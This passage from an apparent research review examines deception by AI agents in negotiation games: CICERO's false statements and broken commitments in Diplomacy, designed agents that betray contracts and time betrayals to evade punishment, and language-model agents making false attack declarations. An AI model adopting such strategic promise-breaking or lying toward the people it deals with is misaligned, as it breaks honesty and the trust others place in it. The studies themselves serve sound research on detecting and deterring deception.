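The statement is false, but it is probably a language-model error. The intents described only moves, so no plan could have included the claim about a girlfriend. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model tended to invent facts about its personal life, because people chat about such things during games and the model had no information about its own situation. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but the filter evidently didn't catch this message.

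CICERO could not have lied about having a girlfriend, because a lie requires believing the statement is false, and nothing in CICERO represented whether it had one. The false belief was still no accident in a wider sense, since the researchers trained a model to write like a person, did not tell the other players that it was a program, and wanted to see whether it could pass as human. If this counts as deception, much of the responsibility lies with the experiment's design.

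### How often CICERO and people broke their word

Park and colleagues chose their examples from 40 games, so the examples cannot show whether CICERO was more or less reliable than a typical human player. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, addressed this with 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO played the remaining powers. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew they were facing a program. CICERO won 20 of the games.

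The researchers collected 27,665 messages and built a program to detect broken commitments. The program translated each message into a formal description of the moves the sender promised, then looked for those moves in the sender's final orders. If a promised move was missing, it recorded a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
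| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to other copies of CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to other people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

On this measure, people broke their word more often than CICERO. But these shares are of all messages, including those that promised nothing, and CICERO wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did. Each CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4, which is nearly the same. A better comparison would be the share of promises broken, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many promises each side made.

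The detector also made many mistakes. Expert players judged 28 of 4,792 messages deceptive. The detector found 20 of those 28 (a recall of 0.71), but it flagged 39 messages in total, so 20 of its 39 flags were correct (a precision of 0.51).

These figures combine messages from people and from CICERO. If CICERO's flagged messages were twice as likely to be real breaches as people's, the gap between CICERO and people would disappear. The detector also missed false offers of friendship, because it looked only for specific moves. In one game, a person playing Italy insincerely accepted CICERO's proposal of an alliance with "Of course!", but the message named no move that the detector could check.

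### How often people said that they were lying

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to mark each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie. They took this method from a 2020 study of lying between human players, in which Denis Peskov and co-authors defined a lie as something the speaker knows to be false and says to deceive the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players to mark anything they felt was deceptive, including hints about alliances they did not intend to honour.

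People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies. They told 273 of these lies to CICERO and 45 to each other, which is 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead report the lies as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, because people sent CICERO more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. The researchers think that people felt freer to lie to a program that would not hold a grudge.

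No equivalent figure exists for CICERO, because it cannot be asked to mark its own lies. The researchers did record its intents, and comparing each message with the intent behind it could separate messages that were false when sent from those that became false later. They used the intents to study persuasion instead.

Lies and broken commitments overlapped little. The experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent, 75 of which the senders had marked as lies. The experts recognised only 3 of those 75 as deceptive, and picked out 13 others that the senders had not marked as lies. In one case, the person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. People evidently make promises in good faith and then change their plans, as Meta's researchers say CICERO does.

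### Why people suspected CICERO

People also marked the messages they received that they suspected were lies. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

These suspicions are very weak evidence of who was lying. In messages between people, recipients suspected 162 lies and were right about 5. Senders had marked 45 messages as lies, so recipients noticed about one in nine. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have found about three lies.

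A more plausible explanation is that players distrusted the program. By the end of a game they could usually tell which of their opponents were CICERO. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and only 17% said the same of the AI players. Some of this distrust may have come from errors that looked like dishonesty. In a test game described in the supplement, CICERO, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move to Venice. It later objected to the move, and Italy had to remind CICERO that it had suggested it.

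Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calls CICERO's messages "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing" in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). His criticism can be reconciled with the finding that 93% of messages matched CICERO's plan, because Meta's experts compared each message with the plan at the moment of writing, while May was describing what CICERO said and did over a whole game.

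CICERO was also less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People adopted 21.1% of other people's suggestions but 10.9% of CICERO's. CICERO adopted 8.6% of people's suggestions. An agent that people distrust and find unpersuasive has fewer chances to deceive them, even if its messages are false.

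### Playing strength with and without the channel

If CICERO won by misleading people, it should have done much worse when it couldn't talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much its messages mattered in 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The speakers had one of three channels, with 60 games for each:

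- ordinary English messages,
- only messages about the game, such as proposed moves,
- random messages from old human games.

The channel limited to messages about the game performed best, yielding 0.2 more supply centers than random messages. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with no benefit or a small loss. Playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more centers. USC Viterbi concludes that negotiation contributed little to CICERO's success.

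The comparison is with random messages, not with silence. A random message might do harm by confusing an ally, or help by sounding friendly. The players receiving the messages were also copies of CICERO, which are not easily persuaded, so the result may not apply to games with people.

Meta's researchers had already run a similar test, in which one agent played against six copies of another. An average player in these seven-player games would score 14.3%. Some of the opponents were imitation agents, which copied how people write and play but lacked CICERO's planning.

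| Version of CICERO | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Messages not based on its plans, and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores incoming ones | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

The imitation agents were too easily swayed by messages. In games between people, players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, and the imitation agents learned to respond as if the messages caused the good treatment. CICERO's score against them more than doubled when it talked, and rose to half of the total when it talked four times as much. It didn't seem to matter whether the messages described CICERO's real plans.

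Brown and colleagues show how easily a false message could mislead an imitation model. Playing England, the model gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. After Russia thanked it for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which it had not agreed to do, it gave Belgium an 85% probability. CICERO's planner is harder to fool because it also considers whether a proposed move is in the player's interest.

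Sending more messages made no clear difference against copies of CICERO. The version that neither sent nor read messages lost about a quarter of its score, but some of this loss may have come from not reading others' messages, which are useful even to an agent that sends none.

The league games also suggest that talking helped CICERO cooperate. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it. Talking raised the number of support orders that matched the other player's actual move from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

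These experiments all measured how well CICERO played or coordinated, and none measured deception. An agent that can talk could mislead others more often without gaining from it, or it could win more games while using the channel honestly. The 180 self-play games might still contain the answer, because they put speaking and silent copies of the same program on the same board. Researchers could compare how often each kind attacked a neighbour it had just supported.

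## Trained agents given a simple channel: contracts, proposals and invented signals

To decide whether CICERO broke a promise, an investigator must first interpret what it promised in English. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by taking Diplomacy agents that could not communicate and giving them a channel that carries only contracts about the next turn. The agents came from Anthony and colleagues, who had trained them to imitate people and then improved them through reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues did not train them any further, so the agents with the channel had no more training in the game than the agents without it.

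### Two ways to make a deal

Under the first protocol, Mutual Proposal, the only contract two agents can make is the "peace" contract described earlier. Each agent decides which of the others to offer peace to, and a contract takes effect if both sides offer it. An agent can be at peace with several neighbours at once.

The second protocol, Propose-Choose, allows more detailed deals. Each agent may send every other agent one proposal, which fixes all the orders both will give on the next turn. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has sent or received, and two agents have a deal if they pick the same one. An agent can therefore have only one partner per turn, and a one-sided offer will probably lose to a better offer from someone else.

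To decide whether to offer peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times. It draws orders for all seven players from the silent agents' usual strategies and uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from each resulting position. It then repeats the simulation with the peace contract in force, redrawing only the two partners' orders that would break it. If its average chance of winning is higher with the contract, it offers peace.

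Exact joint plans are harder to evaluate, because there are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of all the players' orders on a turn. The agent samples some promising orders for each side, pairs them up and scores each pair with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for splitting the gains from a deal. If a deal gives the two sides winning chances of d₁ and d₂, and they would have d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ without it, the score is

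(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

provided that both sides gain. The product is small if either side gains very little, so the rule favours balanced deals.

Each side's chance of winning without a deal depends on what else it could arrange. If A's chance is 0.14 and B's is 0.10, the second deal in the table has the highest score. If B could reach 0.12 by dealing with a third player instead, B would no longer gain from the first deal, and the third deal, which is better for B, would have the highest score.

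| Deal | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | Score if B can get 0.10 elsewhere | Score if B can get 0.12 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0006 | B refuses |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Third | 0.155 | 0.15 | 0.00075 | 0.00045 |

Each agent works through these alternatives for every pair of players, updating its estimates over several rounds, before it makes its proposals.

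### When contracts are binding

Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding, so an agent that agreed to a deal could choose only the orders the deal allowed. They ran 10,000 games for each mixture of agents that could make contracts and agents that could not. Agents that could make contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. This advantage grew with the number of other agents they could make deals with.

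These ratios make the benefit to each talker look larger than it was. If six agents can talk, one is silent and somebody wins every game, a ratio of 2.49 means that each talker wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%, compared with an average of 14.3%. Each talker gains a little, mostly at the expense of the silent agent, because nobody can make a deal with it.

### Why talk seemed to matter less for CICERO

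In the 180 games between copies of CICERO, meaningful messages brought no clear benefit over random ones. Meta's own test of a CICERO that neither sent nor read messages is closer to the contract experiment, because both placed one silent agent among six that could talk.

| Channel used by the other six | Average result of each talker | Result of the silent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts that fix all orders | 15.6% | 6.3% | 2.49 |
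| Binding peace contracts | 15.1% | 9.7% | 1.56 |
| English messages (CICERO) | 14.9% | 10.5% | 1.42 |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of wins, calculated from the ratios, while CICERO's are shares of the score, so the comparison is only rough. Still, being left out of the conversation seems to have hurt CICERO nearly as much as being left out of the peace contracts hurt Kramár's silent agents. The much larger effect of contracts that fix every order needs more explanation.

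Such a contract is binding, so it guarantees that support orders match the moves they are meant to support. A message from CICERO only made some orders seem more likely, and the recipient still checked whether those orders were in CICERO's interest. Negotiating in English added only about half a matching support order per game. A peace contract is also binding, but it only forbids certain actions, and it helped much less.

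The comparison of meaningful and random messages was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its interval reached 0.9 supply centers, and the average player can expect to hold about five.

### The Simple Deviator

Diplomacy players are free to break their agreements, so Kramár and colleagues next removed the guarantee that agents would keep theirs. Some agents, the Baseline Negotiators, still kept every contract and assumed that others would too. The researchers set them against agents they had designed to break contracts.

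The Simple Deviator makes deals the same way a Baseline Negotiator does, then ignores them. It chooses its orders with the same procedure as the silent agent, without expecting its partner to keep the deal. It still won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators.

In any given position, then, the Simple Deviator and the silent agent choose their orders by the same rule, so someone who saw only the board could not tell that one of them was dishonest. Moving an army into a neighbour's undefended province is an ordinary attack for the silent agent, but a breach for an agent that has just agreed to peace. Opening the channel would therefore raise the count of broken promises from zero, even though the agent still chose its moves in the same way.

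This fits the form claim, that the channel changes how deception looks but not how much of it there is, but the results of the games fit it less well. The silent agent and the Simple Deviator choose their moves in the same way, yet the silent agent did worse than the Baseline Negotiators and the Simple Deviator did better. The difference must come from the effect of the promise on the other players. A partner that has agreed to peace stops attacking the deviator, and under Propose-Choose it may use its turn to support a move that the deviator never makes. Without the channel, the other players would not have had these false expectations, which lost them games.

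It is less clear whether the Simple Deviator itself deceives anyone. It regularly causes false beliefs and wins more often as a result. But it offers a contract only when its simulations show that the contract would help if both sides kept it. It does not make the promise in order to mislead, so its behavior probably doesn't count as deception under the intention-based test.

### The Conditional Deviator

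The Conditional Deviator deliberately takes advantage of its partners. Once it has a contract, it simulates the next turn assuming that its partner will comply. It compares the best orders it can find overall with the best orders the contract allows, and breaks the contract if the first set gives it a better chance of winning.

Suppose France, a Conditional Deviator, has agreed to peace with Germany. Keeping the peace gives France a 0.20 chance of winning. Sending its border army into a German province raises that to 0.21, since Germany has promised not to enter the French supply centers that the army leaves unguarded. France attacks, and would do so for a much smaller gain, because its calculation doesn't include Germany's reaction to a broken contract.

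Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, which keep trusting a partner that has broken every previous contract. People learn faster than that, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence of how well a deviator would do against human players.

Even the Conditional Deviator chooses its contracts as if it were going to keep them. An agent that planned its deception would look for the contract that leaves its partner most exposed, offer it and then attack. Kramár and colleagues didn't build such an agent, so their results concern broken commitments, not planned lies. An agent that planned ahead this way might well win more often than the Conditional Deviator.

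### Ignoring and punishing violators

The researchers then tried two defenses, both of which begin when a partner breaks a contract and last for the rest of the game. A Binary Negotiator makes no more deals with the violator. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the violator lose. Where it would normally choose the orders with the highest estimated chance of winning, Vᵢ, it now maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

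where Vⱼ is the violator's chance of winning and α is the weight on punishment, which the researchers set to 1.

Suppose one set of orders leaves the Sanctioning Agent with a 0.15 chance of winning and the violator with 0.20, while another leaves them with 0.13 and 0.10. The first scores −0.05 and the second 0.03, so the agent chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by 0.02 but halves the violator's.

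Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some mixtures reversed it. Punishment worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. Neither defense has a downside among agents that keep their word, because it is never triggered.

Both defenses rely on knowing for certain who broke a contract. In these games, a program can always identify the violator by comparing the orders with the contract. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of agents that learn to communicate, lists the lack of a built-in link between messages and behaviour as a defining feature of cheap talk. The detector of broken commitments in the CICERO study was wrong about half of the messages it flagged. Agents that used such a detector to decide whom to punish would often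 attack a partner who had done nothing wrong.

### A deviator that waits

The Conditional Deviator breaks contracts so readily that it usually provokes punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a good moment arrives. It looks at two numbers:

- φ, the immediate gain in its chance of winning from breaking its contracts,
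- ψ, a measure of how much harm retaliation could do.

To calculate ψ, it finds the strongest of its current partners. If that partner has a chance v of winning and the deviator has a chance u, then

ψ = min(v, 1 − u − v)

The first term is small if even the strongest partner is weak. The second is small if the other players have little chance of winning, because the strongest partner is then the deviator's only serious rival and would probably attack it anyway. When φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another, the agent switches permanently to behaving like the Conditional Deviator.

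"Learned" is a loose description, since the researchers found the two thresholds by trying a grid of values. For each combination, they ran more than 40,000 games with one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, then chose the combination that gave the deviator the highest win rate.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
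| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is tiny. A player that wins 1.7% more often than each of its six opponents wins about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.2% for each opponent. With 40,000 games, the standard error of the ratio of these win rates would be about 1.4%, so unless the final estimates use many more games, the true advantage could easily be zero. The search also picked the best of many combinations, which tends to favour one that did well by chance.

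The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but this doesn't show that breaking the contract caused the wins. The thresholds make it wait until it expects a large gain from breaking a contract and its partners can do little about it, so it was probably already doing well in many of these games.

The high share of honored contracts doesn't rule out a serious betrayal either. A player that keeps 300 promises in a game and breaks one has honored 99.7% of them, but the broken one may have decided the game. Kramár and colleagues point out that people sometimes keep their word in Diplomacy until one crucial betrayal late in the game, and suggest that the game's design rewards this strategy.

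Sanctions may also be hard to keep up. Punishing violators puts an agent at a disadvantage when there are many of them, so agents that could learn might stop punishing or start to break contracts themselves. The researchers examined these incentives and describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games between the same agents could make cooperation more stable.

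None of these agents discovered deception, because the researchers wrote the rules for breaking contracts and the only adaptation was the choice of two thresholds. The experiments show that breaking promises benefits an agent when its partners are trusting, but hardly at all when they punish broken promises. They leave open whether an agent free to use the channel as it liked would learn to make false promises.

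### Selfish agents with proposals or free symbols

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave agents more freedom. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. The game resembles the one with books, hats and balls, but these agents learned only from their scores, not by imitating human conversations.

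The agents took turns naming the items they wanted for themselves, and either could end the game by accepting the other's proposal. If they ran out of turns, both scored zero. The number of turns varied at random between four and ten, because with a fixed limit, the first agent learned to wait and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

Cao and colleagues varied what the agents could see of each other's turns. In one condition, the agents saw each other's proposals, which were moves as well as information because an accepted proposal determined the payoffs. In another, the proposals still counted but were hidden, and the agents could communicate only through cheap talk, using strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. The remaining conditions had both channels or neither.

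Half of the experiment used selfish agents, which each received their own score, and half used prosocial agents, which each received the sum of both scores. The researchers measured success as a share of the highest total the two agents could have reached.

Selfish agents made no use of the symbols. They reached 75% of the maximum with symbols and 77% with no channel. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. A classifier trained to infer the agents' private values from the messages was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for a classifier without the messages. When the selfish agents could exchange both symbols and proposals, they reached 87%, and the improvement came from seeing each other's proposals.

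Prosocial agents did best with the symbols, reaching 99% of the maximum, compared with 95% without a channel. One agent described its values and the other worked out the best split. The classifier could identify those values from the symbols with 81% accuracy.

The selfish pairs had a free channel and conflicting interests, but they developed neither honesty nor lies. They ended up close to a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. This counts against the more reasonable form of the sufficiency claim, that a channel leads to deception wherever interests conflict. An agent can gain from a false message only if messages already mean something to the listener, and these agents never gave them a meaning. The 2017 negotiation bots didn't have to develop meanings because they started with English and a partner that had learned to respond to it.

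The selfish agents that saw proposals behaved a little like those bots. They tended to open with large demands and then settle for less, so this pattern does not require English or human examples. In the one example that Cao and colleagues print, the first agent asks for four strawberries, worth only one point each to it, and drops the demand on its next turn. The demand was more likely a mistake than feigned interest, because the pool contained only one strawberry and both agents would have scored zero if the second had accepted.

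In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent among a community of ten, some of them prosocial. When the agent was selfish, it learned to exploit the prosocial ones. With only the symbol channel open, it collected between 97% and 100% of the maximum possible score against them. But the symbols carried information in only one setting, where the agent was itself prosocial. The selfish agents didn't need to mislead their prosocial partners, who would give them everything anyway.

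### How much conflict signalling survives

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language can emerge only where agents cooperate. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports similar failures among self-interested agents in multi-step social dilemmas. Later experiments suggest that this view is too strong.

Agents can fail to communicate for reasons other than conflict. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) trained agents on simple games in which each chooses an action and a table gives the payoffs. The agents could send messages before acting, but they did not learn to communicate with any of the fixed tables tested, probably because each could learn the other's usual action directly, so a message added no information. When the payoffs changed at random from round to round, the agents did start to use the channel, and both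 benefited when their interests partly agreed.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied how much the agents' interests conflict. A sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, with a fixed angle between the two targets. The sender knows its target and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. Each wants the point to be as close as possible to its own target. Their interests are identical when the angle is 0° and completely opposed when it is 180°, because then every degree closer to one target is a degree further from the other.

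If the receiver learns nothing from the message, it picks a point that is on average 90° from each target. If it learns everything, it picks its own target, and the sender's error is the angle between the two targets. A sender choosing between full disclosure and silence would therefore prefer disclosure if the targets were less than 90° apart. In the experiments, the agents signalled less as the angle grew, and signalling was negligible from 120° on. Standard learning methods can therefore produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict.

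The same researchers returned to the negotiation game. They could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with free symbols, and found that one of the two agents learned to hide its proposals. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did communicate, so the original failure to communicate depended partly on the details of the game and not only on the agents' selfishness.

Most of these experiments measure whether messages carry information, not whether they are honest. One common measure is positive signalling, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines as the mutual information between the state of the world and the message. A sender that always states the opposite of the truth scores as high as one that always states the truth. Noukhovitch and colleagues partly address this problem by distinguishing communication from manipulation, in which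 the sender influences the receiver to benefit itself at the receiver's expense.

### Signals that evolve

Experiments with robots have shown that invented signals can mislead. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) describes earlier work by Floreano and colleagues, who evolved colonies of robots in an arena with food and poison. Communication emerged quickly when the robots in a colony were related or when selection acted on whole colonies. In the 2007 study, Floreano and colleagues also found that unrelated robots selected individually evolved deceptive signals, which made their colonies do worse.

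This is stronger evidence for the channel explanation than the contract experiments, because nobody wrote a rule for deceiving. It also shows the effect of conflict, since related robots with the same channel came to send informative signals. But robots that search for food in the same place have a reason to react to each other's signals that Cao's selfish negotiators lacked. *The value of information* explains that signalling and responding are each pointless without the other, so a population can remain silent even when communication would benefit everyone.

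### A learner that keeps exaggerating

Two recent studies put learning algorithms into Crawford and Sobel's model, where the speaker wants the listener to choose a number that is too high by some amount, called the bias. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulated a speaker and a listener that both learned by trial and error. The pair converged to equilibrium play, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts.

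Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, obtained a different result with a listener that always knows the speaker's current strategy and responds to it as well as possible. Only the speaker learns. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(x, m), of how well message m pays when the true number is x. After sending m and receiving a payoff u, it updates the estimate to

(1 − α) Q(x, m) + αu

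where α is the learning rate. It sends messages with higher estimates more often and occasionally tries one at random.

In their simulations, the true number is one of 21 values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.05 apart. Suppose b is 0.1 and the speaker starts out honest. When the number is 0.30, an honest message leads the listener to choose 0.30, but the speaker would prefer 0.40. By chance, the speaker sometimes sends the message that means 0.40, gets a better payoff and begins to send it regularly. The same happens with other numbers, so messages come to stand for lower numbers than before. The listener then lowers its responses, and the speaker has to exaggerate again.

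At the top of the range, the speaker has no room to exaggerate further, so it sends the same message for several numbers. At the bottom, it stops using the lowest messages, which then reach the listener only by accident. The listener treats an abandoned message as uninformative and chooses something close to 0.5. This suits a speaker whose number is slightly below the middle, so the speaker starts using the abandoned message again, and the cycle continues. Calvano and colleagues call this an escalator. They prove that with a bias larger than half the gap between neighbouring values, here 0.025, the learner never settles on any of the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model.

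A simple algorithm can learn to inflate its messages from payoffs alone, without human examples or any representation of the listener's beliefs. The inflation doesn't fool the listener on average, because the listener always interprets messages by their current meaning. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. The speaker keeps inflating its messages, but the listener still learns more from them than it would from the vague but stable messages that equilibrium allows.

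This outcome depends on how fast the listener learns. Calvano and colleagues show that a listener that learns can replace the all-knowing one if it learns faster than the speaker. They conjecture that with a slower listener, the speaker would overcorrect for responses that had already changed, and its messages would become more extreme or lose their meaning. Kramár's Baseline Negotiator never adjusts, and agents that broke agreements with it won two to three times as often as it did.

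## Language-model agents with the channel switched on or off

Researchers can let a language model send messages, or stop it, by changing a few lines of its prompt, the text that gives it the rules and the state of the game. The model can already make promises and threats without extra training, so the same program can play the same game with and without messages. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 make this comparison, but most measure cooperation or stability rather than deception.

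### Cooperation and stability

Lore and Heydari had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either in silence or with a one-sentence message from each agent before every move. They tested four models in six settings, such as business or international relations, and ran 100 games for each combination. To measure stability, they fitted a smooth curve to the share of agents that cooperated in each round and recorded how far the shares deviated from it. Messages made play steadier in most cases. For Qwen 2.5, the typical deviation in a neutral setting fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

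Steady play isn't necessarily honest, because two agents that promised to cooperate before every round and always defected would have a deviation of zero. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to four games, with 100 pairs of agents per condition, but it also measures only stability. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) switches messages on and off in several repeated games and measures how well the agents coordinate.

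Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, varied the channel more finely. They ran 26,880 games in which two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or one of two other simple games, once or for ten rounds. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompt gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality. Some pairs were silent, some wrote to each other in English, some could send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning, and some saw ten computer-generated random numbers.

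Buscemi and colleagues found that opening a channel had no consistent effect on cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated more when they could write English. Selfish Claude agents cooperated 2% of the time with English, but 53% of the time when they exchanged ordinary decimal numbers. The study did not measure deception, so its results don't distinguish agents that promised to cooperate and then defected from other defectors.

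Their results also show that a lie rate can be impossible to calculate even when the channel is open. In single-round games, they found a significant link between the numbers an agent received and its choice in 21 of the 60 combinations they could test, compared with none of 53 for the random numbers, so the agents' numbers evidently influenced other agents. Many of these numbers came from the payoff table, but Buscemi and colleagues could not work out what they meant and therefore could not check whether the messages were true.

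Even random numbers in the prompt changed how some models played. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated only about 60% of the time with random numbers, compared with at least 85% in the other versions. A difference between silent and talking agents may therefore come from the extra text, whatever its content.

In an earlier version of the paper (January 2026), Buscemi and colleagues reported results only for GPT-4o because they found the other models' play too unstable to interpret. The later results suggest that the channel's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

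### One-word announcements in a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four agents each broadcast one word before playing a Stag Hunt. Each gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3, and one that hunts the stag without the other three gets nothing. The one-word channel raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%, according to *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026).

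This is a very large effect, but the game gives the agents no reason to lie. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt the stag. In Aumann's version with two hunters, by contrast, the one who hunts rabbits does slightly better if the other goes after the stag. The prompt also encouraged coordination by asking each agent which word would most likely convince the others to coordinate with it.

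El Mir and colleagues ran 720 trials of the game, each five rounds long, using six families of models. In some trials, they added a liar, an agent programmed to broadcast "stag" every time and then hunt a hare. The other agents trusted it at first, choosing the stag 98% of the time in the opening round. In the second round, they still chose the stag 43% of the time, even though the group could not succeed while the liar was present.

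Because the researchers wrote the liar's behaviour, this experiment can't show whether a channel leads models to deceive. It does show how they respond to a liar. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama often kept hunting the stag for almost no reward. Qwen and Llama may have believed the liar, or they may have recognised the lies and hoped the liar would change its behaviour.

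El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see which messages. When each agent saw only two neighbours' messages and the prompt mentioned this, the whole group cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without mentioning it in the prompt, the whole group cooperated in every round. But the second prompt also left out the number of players, and cooperation rose from 70% to 100% with this change even when every agent could see every message. Prompt wording can evidently matter a great deal, so a study that switches a channel off needs to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

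### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) counted false announcements and recorded how often agents attacked when they could not make announcements. In their game, 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini form a network and play for up to 40 turns. Each agent builds up industry, green energy and military force, and may attack one neighbour per turn. A stronger attacker wins and takes some of the loser's productive capacity. Industry and excess military force use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

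In some runs, agents could tell their neighbours whether they would attack on the next turn, and whom. The next table compares runs with and without these declarations, which were not binding. In both conditions, agents could see how much industry and military force their neighbours had.

| | No declarations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Runs in which several agents lasted to the end | 60% | 88% |
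| Share of the biosphere left at the end | 26% | 42% |
| Share of agents that survived | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

The percentages are consistent with 15 runs without declarations and 60 with them, which would mean the biosphere collapsed in six of the silent runs and four of the others. The fall in extinction risk is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Declarations did not make the agents peaceful, and more agents were eliminated. The survival figure apparently includes agents that were still playing when the biosphere collapsed, since it would otherwise be below 60% in the silent runs.

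The runs with declarations also differed from the silent ones in other ways. In half of them, the prompt gave agents permission to lie, and in half, agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been. When agents could make declarations but had no permission to lie, they made between 312 and 321 attacks per run, only slightly more than in the silent runs. Runs that avoid a collapse also last longer, which leaves more time for attacks, so the rate of attacks per turn may not have risen.

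Letting agents see their neighbours' resources mattered more. In an earlier set of 96 runs, it almost tripled the number of attacks. An agent that knows which neighbour is weak can choose a target without any messages.

To measure deception, Bhandary and colleagues compared each declaration with what the agent did on its next turn. The two conflicted in 44% of cases when the prompt did not mention lying, and in 65% when it allowed lying. There were three kinds of false declaration:

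- Empty threats, in which an agent declared an attack and then attacked nobody. These rose from about 26% of declarations to about 30% with permission to lie.
- Diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. These doubled from 17% to 34%.
- Backstabs, in which it declared peace and then attacked. These made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations, with or without permission.

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception emerged without permission. But an agent makes its declaration a turn before it acts, and in that time the neighbour it threatened may have armed itself or lost its place in the game. The agent could then break its commitment without having lied. Permission to lie should not affect how often circumstances change, so the increase from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying than the 44% itself.

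The low backstab rate is a share of all declarations, not just promises of peace, so it has the same weakness as the figures for CICERO's broken commitments. If one declaration in ten promised peace, a backstab rate of 1% would mean that agents broke one in ten of those promises. Showing agents their neighbours' records reduced backstabs but left the total share of false declarations about the same.

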